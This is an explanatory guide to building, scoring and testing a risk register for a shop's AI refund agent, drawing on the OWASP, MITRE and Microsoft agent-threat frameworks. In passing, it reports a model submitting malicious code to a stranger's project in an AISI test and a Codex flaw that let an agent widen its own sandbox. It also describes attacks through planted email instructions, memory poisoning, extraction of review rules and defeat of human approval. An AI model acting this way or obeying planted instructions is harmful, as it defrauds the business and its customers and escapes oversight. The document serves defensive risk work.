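Dehghantanha, by contrast, argues that agents have a "qualitatively different attack surface" from earlier applications of language models because they make their own decisions, keep memories between sessions and act through tools. Most of those earlier applications could only produce text, but ordinary software has long stored data and made payments. His claim is therefore compatible with MITRE's, and his paper describes a mixture of model failures and traditional bugs. OWASP also takes a middle position, describing agent threats in its guide as either new or variations on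 existing ones.

A more practical test is whether an existing control still works. The shop can fix the excess permission with existing controls. It can also use them to limit the damage from an injected instruction, but not to prevent the injection, because prompts have no equivalent of the query parameters that keep data separate from commands in a database. Poisoned memory is partly familiar, since companies have always had to protect stored records from tampering. The difference is that an agent may follow a false sentence in its memory as if it were refund policy, which doesn't normally happen with a false sentence in a customer record.

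Harm without an attacker is the strongest case for a new kind of risk. When Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's project in AISI's test, no outsider had tricked it. The nearest older idea is the malicious insider, but the usual warning signs, such as debts or a grudge, don't apply to a model. A team that fully accepted the amplification view might never write that row, because it would start from known flaws and ask how an agent could make them worse.

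For the refund agent, amplification is still the better starting point because it covers most of the ways the shop could lose money and leads to controls the shop can buy or build now. The team then has to look separately for rows where the old control fails or no attacker is involved.

### Published crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches one framework's entries to another's, so that each company doesn't have to do the matching itself. The largest for agents is OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on 1 September. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four OWASP lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act and publications from NIST and ISO. According to SC Media, OWASP has also mapped the ten risks in its 2026 list for language-model applications to nine frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK.

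OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) covers a single standard in more depth. AIUC-1 is a set of requirements that auditors can use to certify AI agents. The crosswalk links these requirements to the ten ASI risks, so a company can look up which risks its AIUC-1 controls relate to, or which requirements are relevant to a given risk. It also identifies eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or stronger requirements, including agents' identities, containing agents while they run, and proof of where components came from. The last of these matters to a shop that depends on LiteLLM and a tracking supplier, because the shop might learn less about those suppliers from a certificate than it expects.

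Mappings can help a team decide what to test. MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, mapped them to ATLAS, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on. Blocking one can disrupt several attacks. MITRE (2026) has also developed scripts that imitate prompt injection against a company's chatbot and let the tester choose the model, so a team may eventually be able to go directly from an ATLAS code to a test.

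Crosswalks lose detail, particularly when a team chains them. The excess permission maps to ASI02, which maps to AIUC-1's general requirements for tool misuse. A requirement to log every tool call could fairly match ASI02 without stopping a refund of $1,800. The team should compare each requirement with its own row and note whether the match is full or partial. CWE 5.0 is a useful model because its entries can now record that two weaknesses overlap and include a note explaining how.

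MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)* links CWE entries to a draft of the web Top 10 (the first release candidate), so a team that copies those links should check them against the final list. CWE 5.0 changed its data format, so a tool that imports CWE codes automatically may need changes. Tools that aren't ready can use version 4.21, which MITRE published with the same update in the old format.

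Even a perfect match shows only that two documents address the same problem. Suppose the shop limits each refund to $200 and records the limit in the row for the injected instruction. A crosswalk links the row to a requirement for limits on tool use, and an auditor confirms that the limit exists. A fraudster then plants an instruction that gets the agent to refund 11 old orders at $190 each, and the shop loses $2,090 although every refund was under the limit. The framework codes were all correct, but the shop also needed a daily limit on total refunds.

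The register should therefore keep codes and evidence in separate fields. Other people can use codes such as "ASI01, CWE-1427, A05" to identify the kind of problem the row describes. The head of payments can see from an evidence entry such as "3 December: sent 50 planted instructions, agent requested 12 refunds, payment program refused 9" that three wrongful refunds still went through.

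## Scoring and ranking the rows

Three of the 50 attacks succeeded, so the head of payments knows that the refund row needs work, but not whether the shop should fix it before the rows about stolen keys or customers' details. The shop has dozens of rows and only a few developers, so it has to decide what to fix first. Most teams do that by giving each row a score.

### Likelihood times impact

The usual method is a five-by-five grid. The team rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings, so each row scores between 1 and 25. The shop might define its ratings like this:

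| Rating | Likelihood (incidents a year) | Impact (loss per incident) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 | Under $50 |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | $50 to $499 |
| 3 | 10 to 49 | $500 to $4,999 |
| 4 | 50 to 199 | $5,000 to $49,999 |
| 5 | 200 or more | $50,000 or more |

Suppose the team makes these estimates for four rows:

| Risk | Incidents a year | Loss each | Grid score | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
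| Agent pays a refund that the policy does not allow | 100 | $60 | 4 × 2 = 8 | $6,000 |
| Agent's server sends stored keys to an outsider | 0.2 | $60,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 | $12,000 |
| Agent discloses a customer's details to somebody else | 0.5 | $40,000 | 1 × 4 = 4 | $20,000 |
| Agent pays the same refund twice | 60 | $30 | 4 × 1 = 4 | $1,800 |

The grid puts the first three rows in the wrong order. Wrongful refunds have the highest score, but disclosures cost more than three times as much in an average year. Disclosures also tie with double payments, which cost about an eleventh as much. This happens because the ratings are ranks, so raising the impact rating from 1 to 5 makes the score only five times larger, while the loss is at least a thousand times larger.

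The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described such errors in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), showing that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes under 10%. Such a grid can also give the same rating to very different risks. On the shop's grid, ten incidents a year at $500 each and 49 a year at $4,900 each both score 9, although the first costs $5,000 a year and the second $240,100.

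Cox also found that a grid can be worse than guessing at random when frequent risks tend to have small impacts and rare ones large impacts. In one of his examples, likelihood and impact each range from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. A risk is "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above it. A "low" risk might be 0.375 × 0.375, or about 0.14, and a "medium" one 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. Every "medium" risk in this example is smaller than every "low" one. The refund agent's risks follow a similar pattern, since wrongful refunds are common and cheap while data leaks are rare and expensive.

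A better-designed grid makes fewer of these errors. Suppose each step on both scales is ten times the one before, starting from one incident a century and a loss of $10, and the team adds the ratings instead of multiplying them. The first three rows then tie at 6, and double payments come last with 5. The tie isn't very informative, but the order is no longer wrong. Singapore's ARC framework sets a minimum for each rating instead of multiplying them, but with a minimum of 3 for both, all four of the shop's rows would drop out.

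Expected losses in dollars have a weakness too, because they depend on guesses about how often rare events happen. If a disclosure happens once in 20 years instead of once in two, the expected loss falls from $20,000 to $2,000 and the row drops to third place. The shop should therefore record a range and note where the estimate came from. The grid doesn't show this uncertainty, because both guesses get a likelihood rating of 1.

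Even a correct ranking of risks doesn't determine which risk to address first, as Cox also pointed out, because controls differ in cost and effect. Suppose a policy check in the payment program costs $2,000 a year and prevents 80% of wrongful refunds, saving $4,800. Keeping customers' details out of the agent's memory costs $8,000 a year and halves the disclosures, saving $10,000. The shop gets back $2.40 per dollar spent on the first control and $1.25 per dollar spent on the second, so it could reasonably start with wrongful refunds, even though they are the smaller risk.

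### OWASP's scoring system for agents

CVSS scores a software flaw from 0 to 10, but it wasn't designed to take account of what an agent might do with the flaw. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS score and adds to it according to the agent's abilities. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. It uses two equations:

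Uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The base score must come from CVSS version 4.0, which rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to connected systems. This suits agents because their tools access other systems. The first bracket in the uplift is the gap between the base score and 10, and the agent's abilities determine how much of that gap is added to the score.

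The assessor gives each factor 0, 0.5 or 1. For the refund agent as first described, with no review and no separate payment program, the scores could be:

| Factor | What earns a full point | Refund agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without human approval | Pays without review | 1 |
| Tools | Broad tools with high authority | Can read orders and make payments, from a fixed list of tools | 0.5 |
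| Language | Plain-language text directly drives its actions | Acts on customers' emails | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | Uses order records and tracking results | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak guards | Nothing checks the model's decision | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | Logs show payments but not where notes came from | 0.5 |
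| Persistence | Long-term memory | Remembers past sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Takes on different roles while running | Uses one fixed account | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | Works alone | 0 |
| Self-modification | Changes its own tools or code | Cannot change itself | 0 |

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP uses 0.97 by default, reasoning that a prompt injection is often ordinary language that anybody can copy, and that attackers can use AI to turn a demonstration into a real attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 (the default) for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the team has tested.

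The row to score is the wrongful refund through a planted instruction. OWASP's worked example for missing logs has a base score of 5.3. It involves a flaw that any standard user can easily trigger over the internet, with limited damage to the accuracy of one system's data. That is close enough to a fraudster who has an order at the shop, so the calculation below borrows the score:

1. The gap is 10 − 5.3 = 4.7.
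2. The ten factors add up to 5.5, and dividing by 10 gives 0.55.
3. The uplift is 4.7 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 2.51.
4. The shop has no tested controls yet, so the result is (5.3 + 2.51) × 1.00 = 7.81, which rounds to 7.8.

OWASP's severity bands are low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10.0), so this row is high. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Score | Band |
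|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | High |
| Staff approve every refund (autonomy falls from 1 to 0) | 7.4 | High |
| The attack is only theoretical (threat multiplier 0.50) | 6.6 | Medium |
| Partial controls (mitigation factor 0.83) | 6.5 | Medium |
| Strong controls (mitigation factor 0.67) | 5.2 | Medium |

Having a person approve every refund is about the biggest change the shop could make to this agent, yet it lowers the score by only 0.4. If the shop tests the change and the reviewers are reliable, it could also count as a strong control, and the score would fall to 5.2. Two careful assessors could disagree by more than two points about the same safeguard, so the shop needs a written rule on where to enter human approval.

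The mitigation factor for strong controls lowers this row's score to 5.2, just below its CVSS base score, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor for the risk. It also caps every row with strong controls at 6.7 (10 × 0.67), however dangerous the agent. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their controls work.

The AIVSS equations don't measure money, so the score can't replace the expected-loss column. A planted instruction that costs the shop $60 could get the same score as one that costs $6,000. AIVSS is more useful for showing why a row scores high. When most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. The register should therefore keep the ten factor scores as well as the total.

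### Arithmetic on ranks

An ordinal scale shows order but not distance, like places in a race. OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP tells assessors not to average scores across findings and to treat scores within one band as equivalent, so 9.4 and 9.7 have the same priority.

The advice is sound, but it also applies to the equations. The factor ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1 are also ordinal, and AIVSS adds ten of them together. This assumes that moving from session memory to long-term memory matters as much as moving from limited to full autonomy. All ten factors have the same weight, although OWASP refers to a "weighted, multi-factor scoring approach".

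The bands don't solve the problem either. In OWASP's worked examples, goal manipulation (7.1) and memory manipulation (8.9) are both high, while identity impersonation (9.3) is critical. A team that follows the rule would ignore the 1.8-point difference between the first two but act on the 0.4-point difference between the last two.

The final scores of OWASP's ten examples are also close together. They run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven critical and three high, although the base scores run from 2.1 to 9.4. Cox found a similar lack of resolution in grids. OWASP expects the uplift to reorder findings significantly, but in these examples it only breaks one tie and moves cascading failures above identity impersonation. The project is also working on a decision tree, which would lead the assessor through questions to a recommended action.

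Some schemes avoid the problem of averaging by basing the result on the worst rating. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates a whole agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as reversibility and data sensitivity. It is a different scheme from Singapore's, which has the same initials. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, whatever its other ratings. The scheme also calculates an average, supposedly to separate low-risk agents from medium-risk ones, but under the published rules the average never changes the result. An agent is low-risk only if every rating is 1, and an average of 1.5 is impossible without at least one rating of 2.

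The refund agent would be in the highest tier because it can carry out transactions. It would stay there even if the shop capped refunds at $20 and had staff approve each one, as long as the agent still made the payments. The tier is a quick way to decide which agents need a thorough review, but it can't be used to rank an agent's rows or to tell whether a control has helped.

### OWASP's ten core risks

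AIVSS comes with its own list of ten core risks. OWASP says that it largely based ASI01 to ASI10 on this list, but the names and the order differ. The December 2025 survey in the last column asked contributors to AIVSS to rank the same ten:

| AIVSS core risk | Main matches in the Top 10 | Place in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agentic AI Tool Misuse | ASI02, ASI05 | Upper middle |
| 2. Agent Access Control Violation | ASI03, ASI10 | Highest |
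| 3. Agent Cascading Failures | ASI08 | Among the lowest |
| 4. Agent Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation | ASI07 | Upper middle |
| 5. Agent Identity Impersonation | ASI09 | Middle |
| 6. Agent Memory and Context Manipulation | ASI06 | Upper middle |
| 7. Insecure Agent Critical Systems Interaction | None | Near the top |
| 8. Agent Supply Chain and Dependency Risk | ASI04 | Middle |
| 9. Agent Untraceability | None | Among the lowest |
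| 10. Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation | ASI01 | Near the top |

An attack on the agent's goal is first in the Top 10 (ASI01) but last among the core risks (AIVSS 10). OWASP says it lists the core risks from most to least severe, as judged by experts, yet the survey in the same document puts this attack near the top. The experts' average ratings were also close together, with the highest and lowest only 31% of the scale apart. A shop shouldn't give a row priority just because of its number in either list. It should also write "AIVSS 10" or "ASI01" in full, since "risk 1" could mean tool misuse or goal hijacking.

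### Votes and incident counts

OWASP's separate Top 10 for language-model applications offers a rare comparison between what experts fear and what databases record. OWASP (2026) published the new edition in early August. The ten risks are:

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | Refund-agent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | An email tells the agent to pay |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A reply contains another customer's address |
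| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The payment key allows refunds of any amount |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A malicious LiteLLM release |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Somebody tampers with the model's training data |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Thousands of emails run up the model bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The agent misstates the returns policy |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, under a narrower name | A customer gets the agent to reveal its instructions |
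| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A search of the agent's notes returns another customer's |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The model's output goes unchecked into a database query |

Earlier editions of the OWASP list relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project tested that judgement against real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, then built classifiers to sort them. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and practitioners' votes for three quarters.

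The practitioner vote and the incident data differed most on prompt injection. Practitioners put it first for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that attacks stopped by defences rarely reach public databases. Invicti notes that misinformation, by contrast, ranked far higher on incidents than in the vote, and it rose from ninth to seventh.

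Accounts differ on where the two methods agreed. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity says they agree most clearly on excessive agency. Invicti finds full agreement only on sensitive information disclosure. Bargury's view suits Zenity's business, but excessive agency did rise three places.

A team needs more than the weights to copy the method. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two rankings, with the lowest score ranked first, prompt injection would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, because it came first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents. If Invicti is right that disclosure came second on both, disclosure would score 2 and take first place. Since prompt injection is still first, OWASP probably combined the rankings in some other way, perhaps by using the size of each risk's lead in the vote.

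### What incident counts miss

An incident reaches a public database only if somebody notices it, works out the cause and reports it. With the refund agent, any of these steps could fail. A wrongful refund looks like any other payment in the log. If staff notice it, they may blame the model when the cause was a planted instruction. Even if staff find the instruction, a small shop has little reason to tell anyone outside the company, and the flaw won't get a CVE number.

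New reporting laws will fill only part of this gap. Constantin notes that since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. The law covers products, not how a company sets up its own agent. A flaw in LiteLLM might therefore lead to a report, but the shop's decision to let its agent pay without review would not.

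Advisory counts also depend on how closely people look for flaws. Help Net Security reports that the workflow platform n8n has 57 security advisories, the most of any agent project OWASP tracks, followed by the coding agent Claude Code with 22 and AutoGPT with 15. n8n may be less secure, more researchers may examine it, or its developers may publish more of what they find. A buyer can't turn these numbers into a likelihood without knowing how many people use each project and how much testing it gets.

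OWASP's dataset has the same limits. OWASP excluded 1,075 incidents, or 14%, because the reports lacked detail, and vague reports may be more common for some risks than for others. Counting incidents also gives a leaked test message the same weight as a leaked customer database.

Experts who vote on risks can take account of attacks that defences have stopped and attacks that nobody has tried yet, but they may overrate the risks they work on or sell products against. Constantin points out that Wilson, who founded the list, is also an executive at the security company Exabeam. The low vote for misinformation suggests that security specialists pay less attention to harm that involves no attacker.

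The shop can get better figures for its own agent. Suppose it makes 2,000 refunds a month, and staff check a random 200 and find three that broke the policy. The best estimate is 30 wrongful refunds a month, although with so few cases the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 86. Even this wide range is more useful to the shop than a global ranking, and the estimate covers wrongful refunds that nobody had noticed. The sample won't reveal much about rare events such as stolen keys, so the shop still has to rely on judgement and other companies' incidents for those.

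### How developers rank agent risks

The agent's developers often make these judgements. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, seven of whom worked on customer support. The researchers picked five risks at random from those each developer considered relevant to their product, and the developer ranked them and explained the order.

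The developers mostly ranked risks by what they could do to the product's success. These are the considerations they raised:

| Consideration | Developers who raised it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Quality of the agent's work | 14 |
| Confidence in the model, tools and design | 14 |
| Whether people would use the product | 13 |
| Existing data protection | 13 |
| Severity of failures in live use | 12 |
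| Legal and regulatory consequences | 11 |
| Fit with business goals | 9 |
| Difficulty of fixing the problem | 9 |

Developers gave broader harms, such as job losses and users' loss of privacy, lower priority than product and business risks. One developer put off addressing the risk of an agent exploiting users' trust because it was much later on the product's roadmap. Another worried less about made-up tool calls because the larger models no longer seemed to produce them.

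The developers also tended to give a risk higher priority when nobody fully understood how to fix it. One developer ranked leaks of company data high for that reason. This makes sense for deciding where to do research, but it can push easy fixes down the list. At the shop, a limit on the payment key might come after work on prompt injection, even though the limit would take an afternoon and reduce the damage from many injections.

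A high rank didn't guarantee that developers would address a risk. Twenty-two developers said that controls added engineering costs, and 12 described a trade-off between controls and the agent's performance. Fifteen had limited ownership of the risk, often because another team had built the component. One developer's team had to work around a vulnerability in a tool because the tool's own team didn't consider it a priority.

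These numbers measure how many people raised a point, not how strongly they felt about it. Because each developer ranked a different random set of five risks, the study can't produce an overall ranking of agent risks. All 35 developers worked for one large company with its own AI ethics board, and developers at a small company may have different priorities and less help.

The findings still suggest that developers should not rank the shop's rows alone. They would probably put wrongful refunds near the top, because paying the right refunds is the agent's job. They might put the disclosure of a customer's details lower, although it has the largest expected loss of the four rows in the grid example. The shop could ask the developers, the head of payments and whoever handles customers' data to rank the rows separately before they meet. If one puts disclosure first and another puts it ninth, they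 should compare their estimates of how often it happens and what it costs before agreeing on a rank.

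## Testing the table for gaps

A risk that nobody thought of gets no score, owner or control, and nothing in the table shows that it is missing. To find missing risks, a team can check its table for gaps that others have found in published lists, and can try to sort real incidents into its rows.

### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks on how well they cover threats to systems of several agents. The team started with an 86-chapter technical description of such systems and had a generative AI model look for threats in each part and explain why each threat differed from the known risks of a single AI system. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the first review, and the team revised or removed threats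 that were redundant, wrong or out of scope.

The final list has 193 items in nine categories. Each framework got a score for each item: 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. An item counts as covered if the score is 2 or 3. These four frameworks came out on top:

| Framework | Items covered (score 2 or 3) | Items with a direct mitigation (score 3) |
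|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Top 10 for agents | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's toolkit for generative AI | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model with matching defences | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations, reached 48.7%. The lowest score was 6.2%.

The right-hand column matters more to a team looking for controls. OWASP's 65.3% represents 126 items, but only 28 of them have a direct mitigation. For the other 98, the reader has to work out how general advice applies.

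Averaged over all 16 frameworks, the weakest category was non-determinism (1.23 out of 3), which covers problems caused by a model's ability to behave differently each time it runs. Data leakage (1.34) and the abuse of trust between agents (1.37) came next. Memory poisoning had the best average, at 1.58.

The shop's table lacks a row for a risk that comes from non-determinism. If the refund agent refuses a claim on Monday, the customer can send the same email on Tuesday and may get a different answer. The event would be "Agent accepts a claim that it has already refused". The payment program could prevent it by keeping a record of refusals and passing repeat claims to staff.

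### How far to trust the scores

The list of threats is the weakest part of the study. An AI model proposed the threats, and although the abstract refers to "domain experts", the description of the first review mentions only one person. Nguyen and colleagues call the threats plausible and the paper an initial version, and they don't claim that anyone has carried out these attacks. Their description of the method doesn't mention a second scorer, so a reader can't tell how often another person would have given a 1 where they gave a 2.

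The scoring weights every item equally, so a framework could deal with injection perfectly and gain very little. Injection has seven items, under 4% of the total, while non-determinism and data leakage have 34 each. Many of the threats also concern the servers and graphics chips that run models, and a business that buys access to a model can do little about these. OWASP deliberately leaves general infrastructure threats to its other guides, but the scoring counts that as a gap.

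Five items scored 1 under every framework. Three involve specialised planning algorithms that the refund agent doesn't use, and one is a catch-all category, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which no framework could be expected to address.

The paper's results contradict the abstract's further claim that no framework covers a majority of any single category. OWASP's 65.3% is an average over the nine categories, weighted by their size, so OWASP must cover at least 65.3% of at least one category. The category scores lead to the same conclusion. On identity and provenance, OWASP averages 2.16 over 19 items, or about 41 points in total. If every item gets the minimum of 1, 22 points remain. Each item can take at most two of those, so at least 11 of the 19 items (58%) scored above 1.

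The abstract's claim may be a garbled version of a chart caption elsewhere in the paper. According to the caption, no category averages 1.6 or more across the 16 frameworks, the level that Nguyen and colleagues take to mean most frameworks give meaningful coverage. This is about frameworks in general, so it doesn't conflict with OWASP's 65.3%. The threshold is only rough, though. If nine frameworks scored 2 on everything in a category and seven scored 1, most would cover it, but the average would be 1.56.

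The percentages are therefore a poor basis for choosing between OWASP's list and the Defense Department's toolkit, which are three points apart. The low share of direct mitigations is a more reliable result, because only a large number of scoring errors could turn 14.5% into a majority.

### What Microsoft added after a year of attacks

In April 2025, the Microsoft team that attacks AI systems published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail (Microsoft, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). This first version relied mostly on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. The team then spent twelve months attacking agents that were in use, and published version 2.0 in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports that the attacks confirmed some predictions, disproved others and revealed unexpected failures.

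Version 2.0 has seven new categories. The last column compares them with the shop's register:

| New category | What goes wrong | Refund agent's register |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third party's tool, template or plugin contains plain-language instructions that change what the agent does. | R5, but only for the payment key |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the job redirect the agent's final aim, without a full takeover. | Wrongful refund through a planted instruction |
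| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have, and a coordinating agent believes it. | None; the refund agent works alone |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on a screen or in an image instructs the agent, although people see nothing unusual. | None; the agent doesn't operate a screen |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later decisions, and no single step sets off a control. | None |
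| MCP and plugin abuse | A server misuses the protocol, for example through a hostile tool description or by overriding another server. | R5 |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when a person must approve. | None |

The shop needs two new rows straight away. The first is for session context contamination. A customer might mention in one email that a manager has already agreed to a refund, and by the fourth email the agent may treat this as settled. The second is for disclosure of the shop's review rules. A customer might ask which refunds go through without review. The answer does no harm by itself, but Microsoft found that many of its most damaging attacks depended on such details, and that asking the agent was often enough to get them. OWASP's Top 10 for agents has no separate entry for such disclosures, so a register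 copied from it would probably lack this row.

Version 1.0 had fewer gaps than the seven categories added in about a year suggest. Microsoft presents goal hijacking as a finer distinction within agent compromise, which version 1.0 already covered, and MCP abuse as an update to an older category on compromised functions. Visual attacks were a clearer gap, since version 1.0 had almost nothing on agents that operate a screen. The new categories also overlap. For example, a hostile tool description from a supplier fits both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse.

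Microsoft gives frequencies only in words. Its testers defeated human approval more consistently than any other control, at a "very high" frequency. Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were both "high", and the testers often combined them. Microsoft doesn't give the number of systems or attempts, so nobody can convert these ratings into a likelihood for the register. The ratings are also based on skilled attackers who were trying to succeed, so they are of little use for judging accidents.

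The finding on human approval still matters to the shop, which planned to hold refunds over $200 for staff approval. The approval step needs its own tests and entry in the evidence field. The payment program should also still check the order and the amount after a person approves the refund.

### What OWASP's records cover

OWASP published *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* on 3 June 2026. The 2025 edition mostly described plausible threats, but the new one, according to Help Net Security, links nearly every category of agent risk to published flaws, vendor advisories or breach reports.

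Most of this evidence comes from coding agents. They make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks, including the five that are growing fastest. The five projects with the most security advisories are n8n, Claude Code, AutoGPT, Dify (13 advisories) and Roo-Code (11), all of which are coding agents or frameworks for building semi-autonomous agents. According to VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, the data is a snapshot of GitHub from April 2026, and advisory numbers seem to follow a project's popularity and community activity as well as its autonomy. A refund agent that a shop builds for itself has no public repository and publishes no advisories, so a table based only on these records would have many rows about running code but very few about paying refunds.

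Some coding-agent flaws still apply to the refund agent. A flaw in OpenAI's Codex tool let the agent's own output change the boundary of the sandbox meant to contain it. The refund agent would have the same weakness if the payment program took the price of an order from the agent's request, because the agent would then be setting its own refund limit. The program should look up the price in the order records, and the register should have a row for what happens if it doesn't.

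OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten ASI categories, which can make a table look more complete than it is. Suppose the shop has a row for each of the six and tests all of them with hostile emails. The table then shows test results for six categories, but the shop has tested only one attack vector. The shop can check for this quickly by counting the different entries in the attack vector column, including "none needed".

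A table can also omit whole agents. OWASP's report includes a model that sorts agents into six types. Infosecurity Magazine lists the lowest as "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff have adopted without the organisation's knowledge. IBM data in the report suggests that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting it. If someone in customer service pastes complaints into a personal AI assistant, reviewing the refund agent's rows won't reveal this. To find such tools, the shop has to ask its staff and check which AI services its computers connect to.

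### A source of incidents for testing

To test its table, a team needs incidents that it didn't use to write the rows. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records from 2022 to 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. It separates actual harm from demonstrations, and counts EchoLeak as a demonstration. The registry also has records of 92 incidents with no attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm.

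Kumar and colleagues matched the records to OWASP's Top 10 categories, ASI01 to ASI10. They placed 36 outside OWASP's scope, mostly failures of machines that don't use generative AI, and gave each of the other 451 at least one code. The Top 10 therefore rarely leaves an incident without a category, but most incidents fit two or three. Of the 451 records, 350 (78%) got more than one code, and the average was 2.14.

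This is weaker evidence of completeness than it seems. The registry's mapping rules supplied all the codes for 175 records, and Kumar and colleagues warn that full coverage doesn't validate the categories. Their employer, Anaconda, also sells security products for agents. The overlap is easier to confirm from another source. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a tool that changes its behaviour after a user has approved it, which fits several of OWASP's agent categories but none exactly.

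The registry can also help check a set of tests for gaps. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 test cases for agents. All of the cases involve an attacker, and they cover only three of the registry's twelve kinds of system. The shop's own tests could be just as narrow, even if they use many emails.

### Two people, 20 incidents

The test takes two people about half a day:

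1. A third person picks 20 incidents that could happen to the refund agent and describes each in a few sentences, without any codes. Some can come from the shop's own log and some from the registry. About a fifth of the registry's records have no attacker, so at least four of the 20 should have none.
2. The two classifiers work separately. For each incident, they mark every row that fits and then the one that fits best, or "no row".
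3. The third person counts the incidents that fit no row and those that fit several, and compares the best fits.

The classifiers must not see each other's answers. In the Agent Incident Registry, a second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement figure. It also helps if neither classifier wrote the rows, because whoever wrote a vague row knows what it was supposed to mean.

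Suppose a tester and the head of payments classify 20 incidents using the register as it stood before the additions suggested above. To keep the example small, they group the rows under four headings. Each line shows the tester's choice, and each column the head of payments' choice:

| Tester | Wrongful payment | Customer data disclosed | Keys stolen | False promise | No row | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
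| Wrongful payment | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Customer data disclosed | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Keys stolen | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| False promise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| No row | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 20 |

For five of the incidents, at least one person found no row. Two others went under different headings because they fit both. These seven are the most useful result of the test, since each one points to a repair:

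| Incident | Tester | Head of payments | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent promises a refund outside the policy, then pays it | Wrongful payment | False promise | Add a rule: if money has left, the incident is a payment |
| The same again, with another customer | False promise | Wrongful payment | The same rule |
| Agent tells a customer its refund limit | Customer data disclosed | No row | Add a row for disclosed limits and tools |
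| A malicious package steals the agent's keys from a developer's laptop | Keys stolen | No row | Widen the row from "agent's server" to any computer that holds the keys |
| Agent refuses a claim and accepts it the next day | No row | Wrongful payment | Add a row for repeat claims |
| Agent tells a customer that a valid claim breaks the policy | No row | False promise | Add a row for wrongful refusals |
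| Agent insults a customer | No row | No row | Add a row for abusive replies |

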